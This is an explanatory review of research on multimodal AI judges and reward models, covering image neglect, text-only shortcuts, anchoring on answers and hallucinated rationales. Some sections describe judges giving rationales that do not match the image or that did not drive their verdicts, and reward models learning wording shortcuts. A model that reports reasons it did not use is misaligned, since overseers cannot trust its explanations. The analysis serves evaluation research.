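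Almost every judge detected a mismatched question, but many missed a mismatched image. A judge can detect the wrong question from the text alone, so the gap suggests that many judges check the text more carefully than the image. However, the wrong question is also a more severe change because it makes the response plainly off topic, whereas a response paired with the wrong image still answers the question and may be internally consistent.

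In one example, the question requires calculating a sum from a note in a financial report and comparing it with the total budget. The researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge's rationale correctly described the image as unrelated but treated this as no obstacle to the task. It evaluated only the response's internal consistency and did not lower the score for the mismatch. In another example, the response used numbers from an image in a calculation. When the researchers blacked out the image, the judge still approved the arithmetic without checking where the numbers came from.

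### Can anyone judge an answer about a black image?

One objection is that some of these inputs can't be judged. A person given a black image would probably report a technical problem, but a judge that has to give a number might reasonably score whatever it can still assess, such as clarity or arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues reran the benchmark with three judges and allowed them to answer "N/A". Across all nine changes, GPT-5 mini abstained on 17.2% of samples, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. With these samples excluded, overall reliability, the average of the nine results, changed only slightly; for GPT-5 mini, it fell from 0.612 to 0.595. They conclude that the option to abstain does not explain away the bias.

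The overall figures combine very different results. When both the question and the image were missing, GPT-5 mini abstained 87.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL 95.6%. The objection is largely right about this test, because these two judges usually declined to give a score when they were allowed to.

The reply is more convincing with a black image alone. GPT-5 mini abstained on 8.8% of samples, Qwen3-VL on 16.1% and LLaVA-Critic on 4.9%. Even if we count every abstention as a full reduction to the minimum score, Bias-Deviation would still be low, at about 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.30 for Qwen3-VL and 0.19 for LLaVA-Critic. However, the runs covered only three judges, and none of the strongest.

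At least one of the questions can be answered sensibly without the photograph. It asks whether the facade of a logistics building is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal paneling, and the response is metal, partly because large warehouses typically use it. A judge that keeps its score fairly high on such a question isn't necessarily ignoring the image. Human reviewers were supposed to remove such questions, but it is unclear how many they missed.

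### Editing one detail

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Zou and colleagues tested no judges newer than late 2025, and most were older. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested eight older judges and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which they added in August 2026. Their edited images also still show a clear answer to the question, so the input can still be judged.

Suppose a chart has a bar of 40 and a response reads it as 45. The judge should mark the response down. The researchers then edit the chart so that the bar really does reach 45, leave the response unchanged, and ask again. A judge that uses the image should now change its verdict. They also re-encode the original image without altering its content, to find out how often the verdict changes for no good reason:

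grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfectly grounded one scores 1. On average across four datasets with 242 cases in total, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.43, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20 and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B −0.01.

A judge may use the image and still miss the edit, so Khanbayov and Kurban argue that the lowest scores don't prove those judges don't use the image. They therefore add a detection test, in which the judge scores two responses to the unedited image, one correct and one with a single visual error. The detection rate is how often the judge scores the correct one higher. The two responses are meant to be equally plausible as text, so a judge that didn't use the image would succeed at most half the time.

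Gemini-3.5-Flash had a detection rate of 0.87 and GPT-4o one of 0.65, both above what a blind judge could achieve. The researchers show that the gap between the two measures has two sources:

detection rate − grounding score = missed edits + verdicts that change after re-encoding

For GPT-4o, the gap is 0.65 − 0.43 = 0.22. Missed edits account for 0.13 of this and unstable verdicts for the other 0.09. The grounding score therefore understates how much GPT-4o uses the image.

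On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision always detected the error in the original image but had a grounding score of zero, though this extreme result rests on only 22 cases. The equation also assumes that the verdict depends on a single visual detail and that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. With yes-or-no details, which make up two of the four datasets, any misreading produces the false value, so the equation needs an adjustment.

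Averaged over all four datasets, the detection rate was 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.48 for Llama-3.2-Vision. Neither average exceeds the limit for a blind judge, so they don't show whether the judges used the image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted strongly to mismatched images, with a Bias-Deviation of at least 0.86. It evidently detects when the whole image is wrong but is much less reliable when the error is one detail in a chart or diagram, so a judge that passes a coarse test of grounding may still fail a finer one.

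Limited perception can also lower the image reliance score, since an image can't improve the verdict if the judge can't make out the relevant detail. But limited perception is a poor explanation for a high score with a black image, because a black image is so different from the original.

### Training a reward model without images

The tests so far examine judges that are already trained. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied what a reward model learns during training. They replaced the text output of InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, with a layer that produces a score. This makes their reward models discriminative, so the results apply only indirectly to judges that generate a rationale.

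The researchers used three sets of preference pairs, labeled in different ways. GPT-4V rated the answers in VLFeedback, people corrected answers in RLHF-V, and POVID's developers inserted false details into good answers. The researchers trained one model on each dataset and tested each one on held-out pairs from all three. This gave three tests on pairs from the same dataset the model was trained on and six on pairs from a different dataset.

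The models were right 91.4% of the time on average on familiar data, but only 68.1% of the time on new data. The model trained on POVID dropped the most, from 100% on POVID to 47.8% on RLHF-V, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers then repeated the training without images. On familiar data, the text-only models did almost as well:

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
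|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Comparing the first two rows tests reliance on the image, and they differ by 2.8 points on average. The last row shows that the datasets contain text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the label without the image. A model can't learn from text alone which answer describes a picture correctly, so the 99.5% accuracy on POVID must come from traces of how its developers made the wrong answers.

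Li and colleagues identify one such trace in POVID, where the answers altered to include false details often also contain descriptions unrelated to the question. For example, if the question asks for the color of a bus, the good answer might be "red", while the altered one says "blue" and also mentions people waiting nearby. A reward model can learn to penalize the irrelevant remark without checking the color. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one such pair, the model no longer scored the correct one higher.

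Length is another possible shortcut. The better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would often be wrong on RLHF-V. This may help explain the poor transfer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only models remained highly accurate on familiar data even after the researchers balanced the lengths. The amount of data wasn't decisive either, since cutting the VLFeedback model's training instructions from 79,000 to 3,000 only lowered its accuracy on new data from 79.3% to 78.8%.

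Once a model has learned a shortcut, the training loss does little to push it to use the image. If the model scores the better answer two points higher from the wording alone, the loss is already down to about 0.13. Li and colleagues suggest that text patterns are also easier to learn, because an image contains far more fine detail than a short answer. Dividing the images into more pieces, which makes small details easier to pick up, helped somewhat on new data but did not solve the problem. The researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during training, so it could not learn to extract new visual features.

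To find out how much the shortcuts matter on new data, the researchers split each test set into the examples the text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The model trained with images was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six tests.

Some of this difference would appear even without shortcuts. The two models start from the same weights and learn from the same pairs, so many of the same cases are probably difficult for both, and both will seem to fail when the label is wrong. A comparison with an unrelated model of similar accuracy would show how much of the 39.5 points is specific to text-only shortcuts.

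### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the data unchanged. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without, and use the text-only copy to decide how much each pair should count:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image)

The loss of the copy with images is then multiplied by this weight. Suppose the text-only copy uses a shortcut to get a pair right, with a loss of 0.13, while the copy with images gets it wrong, with a loss of 2.13. The weight is only about 0.06, so training on the pair does little to teach the copy with images the same shortcut. The weight is 0.5 if both copies have a loss of 2.13, and it rises to 0.94 if only the copy with images gets the pair right. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so the method adds no computation when the reward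 model is in use.

Average accuracy on new data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on new data. By the researchers' own measure, the models also relied less on the text-only shortcuts in all six tests.

The gain is substantial, but it doesn't prove that the models now use the image more. The weights favor any pair that is hard for the text-only copy, including pairs that depend on subtler patterns in the wording. Testing the reweighted models on new data without images would help separate these explanations. If they have learned to rely more on the image, their accuracy should fall further than that of the ordinary models.

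## When a judge accepts a false description, has it failed to see or failed to judge?

A judge that accepts a false description may have misread the image, or it may be able to read the image correctly and accept the description anyway. Developers need to know which, because better vision would reduce misreadings but might not stop the judge from accepting descriptions that contradict images it can read.

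Judges fail in both ways. When researchers tested two open judges on answers with altered visual details, the judges could correctly answer a question about the image in 54% and 60% of the cases they misjudged.

### Perceptual judgment bias

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's systematic failure to penalize answers that make false claims about the image. In their notation, s(x, r) is the score the judge gives answer r, where x contains the question and the image. The judge makes an error when:

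s(x, wrong answer) ≥ s(x, correct answer)

Equal scores therefore count as an error too.

The bias has two modes, which differ in what the judge itself perceives. Suppose an image shows three mirrors and the wrong answer says there are four. One judge also counts four, so it rewards the wrong answer for matching its own mistaken count. Another judge counts three when asked, yet scores the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one. If π\*(v) stands for the facts that people have verified in image v, and π_judge(v) for what the judge perceives, the two modes are:

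- insufficient perceptual capability: π_judge(v) ≠ π\*(v)
- response anchoring: π_judge(v) = π\*(v)

In both modes, the wrong answer's claims about the image differ from π\*(v).

Response anchoring can occur within a single rationale. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks how many more Nobel Prize winners Canada had than Italy in the 1990s. The table in the image lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, but the answer gives 7 and 3, a difference of 4. The judge is Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open vision-language model whose training as a judge used only text. Its rationale gives the table's figures correctly and calculates a difference of 7, but then repeats the answer's figures and calls them accurate. The judge scored the answer 5 out of 5, while the human score was 1.

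### How common is each mode?

Park and colleagues measured the two modes using questions from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They paired correct answers with versions that had false visual details but plausible reasoning, and they also asked each judge about the image directly. When a judge misranked a pair, they attributed the error to insufficient perception if it also failed the direct question, and to response anchoring if it answered that question correctly.

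The table gives the results as percentages of all pairs. The last judge is one they trained themselves, starting from Flex-Judge-VL-7B.

| Judge | Correct | Insufficient perception | Response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The direct question is an imperfect measure of perception. A judge may guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, which would make response anchoring look more common than it is. It may also read a chart correctly but then miscalculate, which would count as insufficient perception.

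The breakdown also covers only the errors, so we can't use it to work out how much misperception raises the risk of an error. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80% of the direct questions correctly. It would then have misranked 16.4 of every 80 pairs where it answered correctly (20.5%) and 14 of every 20 where it didn't (70%). An error would be more than three times as likely when the model misperceived the image, even though most errors were classed as response anchoring.

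Park and colleagues also tested answers with both false visual details and faulty reasoning. The baseline judges were more than 80% accurate on these, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when only the visual details were wrong. The researchers conclude that judges reliably reject a false description only when the reasoning is also bad. That is plausible, but an answer with two faults also gives a judge two chances to notice one. Answers with faulty reasoning and accurate visual details would make a fairer comparison.

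### Judges that contradict their own answers

Zou and colleagues describe a similar contradiction in larger models. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer says the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the answer with the invented name. When the researchers ask the same model the question directly, it answers that the image doesn't show the name.

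They write that this happens "often", but they give only examples, not a rate. Not all of the examples show a judge ignoring what it has correctly perceived. In one, the question is what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. GPT-4o gives the right text when asked directly. As a judge, it prefers an answer that places this text on the right page, and its rationale places the text there too. So the model's reading of the image seems to have changed once it was given the two answers. A direct question tests what a model can perceive under good conditions, and it may perceive something different while judging.

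*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how often the contradiction occurs. The researchers tested 14 judges, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, partly on 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on average but rejected only 84% of the wrong answers. This fell to 77% when the researchers attached a persuasive explanation to each wrong answer.

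These averages set a lower limit on how often a judge answers a question correctly but still accepts a wrong answer to it. The judges accepted 16% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but they answered only 6.8% of the questions incorrectly. Even if they accepted the wrong answer to every question they failed, the contradiction occurred in at least 9% of all cases. With persuasive explanations, the minimum is about 16%. Some of these cases may reflect random variation between runs rather than a stable contradiction, and harder questions could give different rates.

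### Does the answer influence the judge?

One possible cause is anchoring, where the judge starts from the answer's claims instead of making its own assessment. Park and colleagues give an example in which an answer says that two flasks contain nine and seven green particles. A baseline judge starts to recount the particles in the second flask but doesn't finish. It writes in its rationale that the real number might be different, then falls back on the answer's figure of seven. It accepts both counts and gives the answer a score of 5, while the human score was 1.

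Cai and colleagues tested a version of this idea by keeping the image, question and answer the same and changing the justification attached to the answer. Their main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, all by GPT-5.4 mini, and the judges evaluated one answer at a time. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no justification and 29.7% when there was a plain one. Deliberately persuasive justifications had about the same effect as plain ones.

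Judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability = z(rejection rate for wrong answers) − z(rejection rate for correct answers)

criterion = ½ [z(rejection rate for wrong answers) + z(rejection rate for correct answers)]

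Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower criterion means the judge accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, discriminability is 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more lenient toward all answers but did not clearly change how well they distinguished right from wrong.

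An explanation's effect depended on its content, not simply on the extra text it added to the prompt. Generic text that gave no support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

Some judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna also improved. The eight open models were the most affected, and their rejection rates fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

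This is good evidence that explanations can sway judges, but it doesn't show that an answer without an explanation changes what a judge perceives. It is also unclear how far the result applies to pairwise judging, because if both answers come with equally plausible explanations, the judge may become more lenient toward both and still prefer the same one.

### Rating instructions and the use of visual evidence

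The judge's instructions may also contribute. Zou and colleagues point out that common judging prompts ask for helpfulness, depth and level of detail as well as accuracy. Park and colleagues' evaluation prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, and level of detail". A judge following such a prompt could reasonably give some credit to a detailed answer containing a false claim.

This is still a conjecture, because neither group reports judging the same answers with and without the criteria that reward detail. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Cai and colleagues asked judges only whether the answer was correct, and the judges still accepted many wrong ones. But the wording of the instructions matters. When Cai and colleagues told ten judges to decide conservatively, rejection of wrong answers with persuasive explanations rose by 25% on average, although one judge got slightly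 worse.

Park and colleagues favor a third explanation, that judges fail to connect the visual evidence they recover with the reasoning behind the verdict. This nearly restates response anchoring, and their experiment doesn't identify a mechanism inside the model. They also cite research suggesting that vision-language models pay too little attention to the image when the text is much longer. That could apply to judges, whose prompts contain whole answers, but that research concerns models answering questions.

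If the connection is weak, having the judge write its own answer before giving a verdict should help, but the results are mixed. In tests by Cai and colleagues, this raised rejection of wrong answers by 13%. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own answer as a reference when it compared pairs of answers. On pairs where the less detailed answer was correct, accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. On the other pairs, it fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, partly because the judge rejected true details that its own answer didn't mention. Overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%.

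The small gain on the first group of pairs is hard to explain if GPT-4o can usually answer correctly and merely fails to use its answer. Either its own answers were often wrong or incomplete, or it kept choosing the more detailed answer despite having a correct reference.

### Training a judge on altered answers

Park and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with a dataset of answers that contain controlled visual errors. They started from MMPR, a collection of preference pairs that covers photographs, charts, mathematics and documents, and built each example in four steps:

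1. A strong model such as GPT-5 checks the preferred answer against the known solution, and the researchers discard it if the two don't match.
2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but don't appear in its text, such as colors, counts or positions.
3. It rewrites the answer with some of these details changed and the structure of the reasoning intact.
4. It writes another version that also contains a logical error.

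For example, the question might ask how many mirrors remain if someone removes one of the three in the image. The correct answer states that there are three mirrors and concludes that two remain. The version with a visual error states that there are four and concludes that three remain. The version with both errors states that there are four and concludes that five remain. The researchers kept only the altered answers that reached a wrong conclusion. They report a dataset of about 3,000 examples, although their category counts add up to about 3,800.

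They then trained the judge with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. For each example, the judge makes five attempts to score the three answers, with a rationale each time. The target order is the correct answer, then the one with a visual error, then the one with both errors. Each attempt in the required format earns a reward that works out as:

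reward = 1 − (number of swaps between neighbors needed to reach the target order) / 3

A perfect ranking earns 1 and a completely reversed one earns 0. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the five rewards are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, the average is 2/3. Training then makes the two perfect attempts more likely and the reversed one less likely.

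This reward gives 2/3 to a judge that ranks the answer with a visual error above the correct one, as long as the judge ranks the answer with both errors last. The training is supposed to prevent that mistake, yet the reward penalizes it no more than putting the two wrong answers in the wrong order.

The trained 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on altered answers still rose from 76.6% to 85.7%, and its response anchoring fell from 14.1% of pairs to 7.6%. But the test answers contain the same kind of alteration as the training answers, so the judge may have learned to recognize traces of the rewriting, as text-only reward models did with other artificially altered answers. Training a second judge on the same examples without images would help rule this out.

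The gains were smaller on the ordinary answers in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, where pairwise accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466, which Park and colleagues call comparable to GPT-4o's 0.439. However, GPT-4o's figure is a simple average over 14 datasets, and the same calculation gives only 0.350 for the new judge, up from 0.303 before training.

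Much of the improvement in scoring also came from general preference training. With 10,000 training samples per version, ordinary MMPR pairs raised the reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Pairs with altered answers raised it to 0.458, and the ranking reward brought it to 0.476. This comparison didn't include the test on altered answers, so the specialized data may have reduced perceptual judgment bias more than these correlations indicate.

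## Why do judges write rationales that the image does not support?

Judges sometimes write unsupported rationales because they misread the image, but training contributes too. Developers often reward a judge only for reaching the correct verdict, or train it to imitate rationales from a larger model, and neither practice requires the rationale to be true.

In tests on internet memes, an automated check found no support in the image for about a quarter of the visual statements in models' rationales. Some newer training methods target the rationale as well as the verdict, but most of them test whether the rationale helps predict the correct verdict, not whether it is true.

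### False, irrelevant and unused reasons

Suppose a photograph shows three boats in a harbor, one with a blue sail, and the question is how many boats there are. Answer 1 is three and Answer 2 is four. A judge that correctly chooses Answer 1 can still give a bad rationale in several ways.

The rationale may contain a false statement about the image, such as "Answer 2 mistakes the lighthouse for a boat" when there is no lighthouse. It may contain only true statements that are irrelevant to the verdict, such as "one boat has a blue sail". Or it may be true and relevant but play no part in the verdict. For example, a judge might write "there are three boats" but choose Answer 1 only because it came first, and would have chosen the answer "four" if that had come first instead.

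A judge can reach the correct verdict even when its rationale is false, is irrelevant, or had no influence on the verdict. Accuracy doesn't reveal these faults, so each one needs its own test. Researchers can find false statements by comparing the rationale with the image, and irrelevant ones by considering whether they give any reason to prefer one answer. To learn whether the rationale influenced the verdict, researchers have to change it, for example from "three boats" to "four boats", and see whether the judge chooses differently.

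A false statement can also be harmless. If the judge wrongly writes that all the sails are white but correctly counts three boats, the mistake does not affect the comparison. A mistake matters more when it concerns a point where the answers differ.

### How often are the statements false?

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al., 2024), people looked for hallucinations in the analyses that judges wrote before their verdicts. Hallucinations were more frequent when a judge ranked several answers at once than when it compared two or scored one. The researchers then had judges first consider the image and the instruction, both together and separately. This reduced hallucinations by 28% to 49% on a set of difficult cases, but agreement with human verdicts fell in wider tests.

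These figures are reductions, so they don't show how common the hallucinations were. All nine are multiples of 1/39, which suggests a small sample. The models are also long out of date.

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates, but for safety classifiers rather than reward models. Each classifier reads a meme, writes a rationale and labels the meme harmful or not. The memes come from four collections: Harm-C (COVID-19), Harm-P (US politics), MAMI (misogyny) and PrideMM (the LGBTQ+ Pride movement).

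To check a rationale, they remove the verdict and have a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, separate description from interpretation. The same model splits the description into single facts about objects, colors, numbers, other attributes and relations. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then looks at the image and decides whether it supports each fact. The result is the visual evidence score:

visual evidence score = supported visual facts / all visual facts in the rationale

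For example, a rationale might make four claims: there is a man, he wears a hat, the hat is red, and he is holding a bottle. If only the color is wrong, the score is 0.75. The researchers average this score over all rationales in a collection.

The table shows the remainder, the average percentage of facts without support, for models that wrote an ordinary rationale in a single pass.

| Model | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
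|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.7 | 23.6 | 18.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 30.9 | 25.5 | 19.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 27.2 |

The 20 results average 24.2%. Larger models were not consistently better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had more unsupported facts than the 7-billion-parameter version on every collection, but the larger version of Qwen3-VL did better than the smaller one.

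Probably much more than 24% of rationales contain at least one unsupported fact. If each rationale contained five facts and the errors were independent, about three in four would contain at least one error.

Some of these apparent hallucinations, however, may be mistakes by the checking model. Suppose that 15% of the facts are really false, and that the checking model is wrong about one fact in ten, whether the fact is true or false. It would correctly reject 13.5% of all facts and wrongly reject another 8.5%, for a measured rate of 22%. The checking model may also approve false statements if it misreads images in the same way as the models it checks. It appears to be Qwen3-VL-32B, which is one of the five models in the table and had the lowest rate on three of the four collections. Comparing its judgments with human checks would show how much these problems matter.

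Wang and colleagues also tested whether rationales without visual errors correctly identified why a meme was harmful. They compared each stated reason with annotations of the meme's target, type of harm or stance. The three newer models gave the wrong reason for 8.5% to 45.1% of the memes they correctly labeled harmful. The highest figure comes from PrideMM, where the annotation covers only the meme's stance, so a model could give another sensible reason and still be marked wrong.

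These rates may not hold for reward models, which also receive candidate answers. Memes are unusual images, and the classifiers had to describe the image first, which makes statements that have little to do with the label more likely. But the classifiers write a rationale and then a verdict, as judges do, and developers have built several judges on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So we can reasonably expect judges to reach correct verdicts with false rationales too, though we can't say how often.

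### Expectations from language

A language model learns which words usually occur together, and these expectations may override weak evidence from the image. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a table set with plates and knives but no forks. If the model's expectations favor forks by 9 to 1 and the visual evidence favors their absence by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 in favor of forks, treating the two as independent. If the photograph were sharp and the visual evidence favored their absence by 90 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 against forks.

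Models don't perform this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how a model can use the image and still describe something that isn't there. In a judge, the expectation could also come from a candidate answer. If the answer mentions a fork, the judge is more likely to mention one in its rationale.

Wang and colleagues found that statements about attributes and relations were wrong more often than statements about basic visual facts. That fits this explanation, because fine details usually provide weaker visual evidence than whole objects. But the support is indirect, since the checking model may also find fine details harder to verify. The paper also classifies object counts inconsistently, as basic facts in the main text and with attributes in the appendix.

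A more direct test would have the same judge write rationales with and without the image. If its false statements with the image often matched statements in the rationales it wrote without the image, language expectations would be a likely source of the errors. Otherwise, misperception of the image would be more plausible.

### Early mistakes

A model builds on its own earlier text, so one false statement can lead to others. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a model called Thyme on a meme of a man with a bottle of bleach, captioned "Sir...it's time for your medicine" and "I hear it kills the virus". Thyme first described the bottle as a container of cough drops. It then cropped the image for a closer look, repeated that the man was holding cough drops, and labeled the meme not harmful.

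The verdict makes sense given the mistake, because cough drops would make the meme a harmless joke. However, the first statement didn't necessarily cause the second, since Thyme could have misread the bottle twice.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra steps they added can cause a similar problem. The judge first interprets the image and answers the question itself, then builds on that text, so a hallucination in it can undermine the final judgment. This would explain why their judges hallucinated less but agreed less with people, although the researchers didn't test the explanation separately.

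An early statement in a rationale doesn't fully determine what follows. In the Nobel Prize example from the previous section, the judge first wrote the correct figures, then replaced them with the false ones from the answer. Researchers could measure the effect of early statements by starting a judge's rationale with either a true or a false sentence and counting the errors in the rest. The false sentence should concern something the judge normally reads correctly, so that misperception doesn't explain the later errors.

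### Rationales copied from a teacher

Developers often train a judge on rationales written by a larger model, called the teacher. This training raises the probability that the judge assigns to every word of a rationale, even if the rationale is false. If the teacher misreads a 3 on a chart as an 8, the judge learns to write "8" for an image that shows a 3.

*VL-GenRM* (2025) describes the problem as circular. Developers need good data to train a strong vision-language model, but they rely on strong vision-language models to produce that data. Without information from another source, the new model may learn the mistakes of the model that produced its training data.

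A common precaution is to keep only rationales that lead to the correct verdict. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), for example, the first stage of training uses examples that the teacher, a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters, judged correctly. Such a filter removes some false rationales but not all. Suppose 20% of the teacher's rationales are false, and the verdict is correct after 90% of the true rationales and 50% of the false ones. Then about 12% of the rationales that pass the filter are false.

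Even an accurate teacher could lead a student to invent details if the teacher can resolve finer detail in the image. Suppose the teacher correctly reads a date in tiny print, but the student's vision encoder doesn't preserve it. The student can't learn to read the date from this example, but it may learn that a good rationale includes a specific date, and then make one up for the next document. One could test this conjecture by training two students on the same images, one with rationales that include details the students can't make out and one with those details removed, and comparing how often each student invents such details.

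### Training that rewards only the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge makes its own attempts and receives rewards for them. Many developers reward only the outcome. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* defines this as a reward of zero for every token except the last, which receives a reward for the complete response. Such a reward does not indicate which statements in the rationale were good or bad, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

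Suppose a judge makes eight attempts to choose between two answers and invents a false rationale each time. Its verdicts are no better than guesses, so about four will be correct. Say that exactly four are, and that each correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. Under group relative policy optimization, the method from the previous section, the group's average reward and its standard deviation are then both 0.5. The four correct attempts therefore get a normalized reward, called the advantage, of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the four wrong ones get −1. Training makes the correct attempts more likely, including their false rationales.

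Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't always favor false rationales. In this example, training also makes the four attempts with wrong verdicts less likely, and their rationales are just as false. Now suppose that four attempts read the image accurately and reach the correct verdict, while the other four have invented rationales and only two of those reach the correct verdict. The average reward is 0.75. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so the attempts with accurate rationales average +0.58 and those with invented rationales average −0.58. Training then favors accuracy overall, because accurate rationales lead to correct verdicts more often.

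This indirect pressure disappears when the judge can find the better answer from clues in the wording, without the image. All eight verdicts may then be correct, in which case every attempt has an advantage of zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, even if all the rationales are false. Earlier experiments on text-only reward models showed that many preference pairs contain such clues.

The meme study's results are consistent with this account. Standard group relative policy optimization raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's labels from 63.7% to 70.4%, while the average share of supported facts fell from 76.7% to 75.4%. The drop is small and may be noise, but the descriptions clearly did not become more accurate along with the labels. The paper does not specify which rewards this baseline used. They were presumably for the label and the format, since the paper's own method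 adds rewards for supported facts and useful tool calls to those two.

### Keeping rationales that predict the label

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the rationales before a judge learns from them. Their judge evaluates generated images, not text answers about images, but developers could use the same method for either.

The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives a request, two generated images and a hint that reveals which image people preferred. It writes a rationale for that preference. The researchers then show the teacher the images and the rationale without the hint and ask it to predict the preference. They keep the rationale only if the prediction matches the human label. About 72% of rationales pass. A student model with 8 billion parameters then learns to write such rationales without seeing the label.

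The researchers derive this procedure from a lower bound on the probability of the human label:

log p(label | images) ≥ average of log p(label | images, rationale) − KL( q(rationale | images, label) ‖ p(rationale | images) )

Here q describes the rationales that the teacher writes when it knows the label, and p describes the student. The first term on the right is high when the rationales make the label easy to predict. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the teacher's rationales differ from those the student would write without the label, and training is meant to make this difference small.

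Neither term directly measures whether a rationale is true. A true rationale may be easier to produce from the images, but a stock phrase that suits most pairs may be too. The filter tests only whether the rationale helps predict the label.

The researchers nevertheless describe the filter as a way to discard hallucinations. Their example is a rationale containing the false claim that "Image B has distorted text." If people preferred Image B, this claim supports the wrong label, and the filter may well remove it. But if they preferred Image A, the claim supports the correct label. The teacher sees the images again and could notice the mistake, but it is the same model that made the claim.

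The format of the teacher's rationale may also weaken the check, because the rationale gives scores for both images and names a winner on each aspect of quality. If these lines remain during the check, the teacher can recover the label from them without using the reasons.

The method improves verdicts. The student chose the preferred image in 64.2% of text-to-image comparisons on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 57.4% for a student that learned directly from the same teacher without this procedure. On edited images in GenAI-Bench, the figures were 80.1% and 62.8%. These results don't separate the effect of the hint from that of the filter. They also measure only the accuracy of verdicts, not whether the student's rationales contain fewer false statements.

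### Rewarding rubrics that help a second model

Proxy-GRM, the judge in *Rationale Matters*, writes a rationale that first lists criteria for a good answer (a rubric) and then applies them to the two candidates. The paper argues that when developers reward only the verdict, the judge may learn to write a rubric that justifies an answer it has already chosen.

To reward the rubric too, the developers train a second model, the proxy, to follow rubrics. The proxy receives the image, the question, both answers and the judge's rubric, but not the judge's evaluation or verdict. If it chooses the better answer, the judge earns a reward for the rubric:

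reward = verdict reward + rubric reward + 0.5 × format reward

The verdict and rubric rewards are +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and the format reward is 1 or 0. If the format is right, the judge receives 2.5 when both it and the proxy choose correctly, 0.5 when only one does and −1.5 when neither does. The judge therefore receives less for a correct verdict when its rubric leads the proxy to the wrong answer.

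The rubric reward raised overall accuracy on *VL-RewardBench* from 72.2% to 75.2%. It made little difference on *Multimodal RewardBench*, where accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.6%, and none on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

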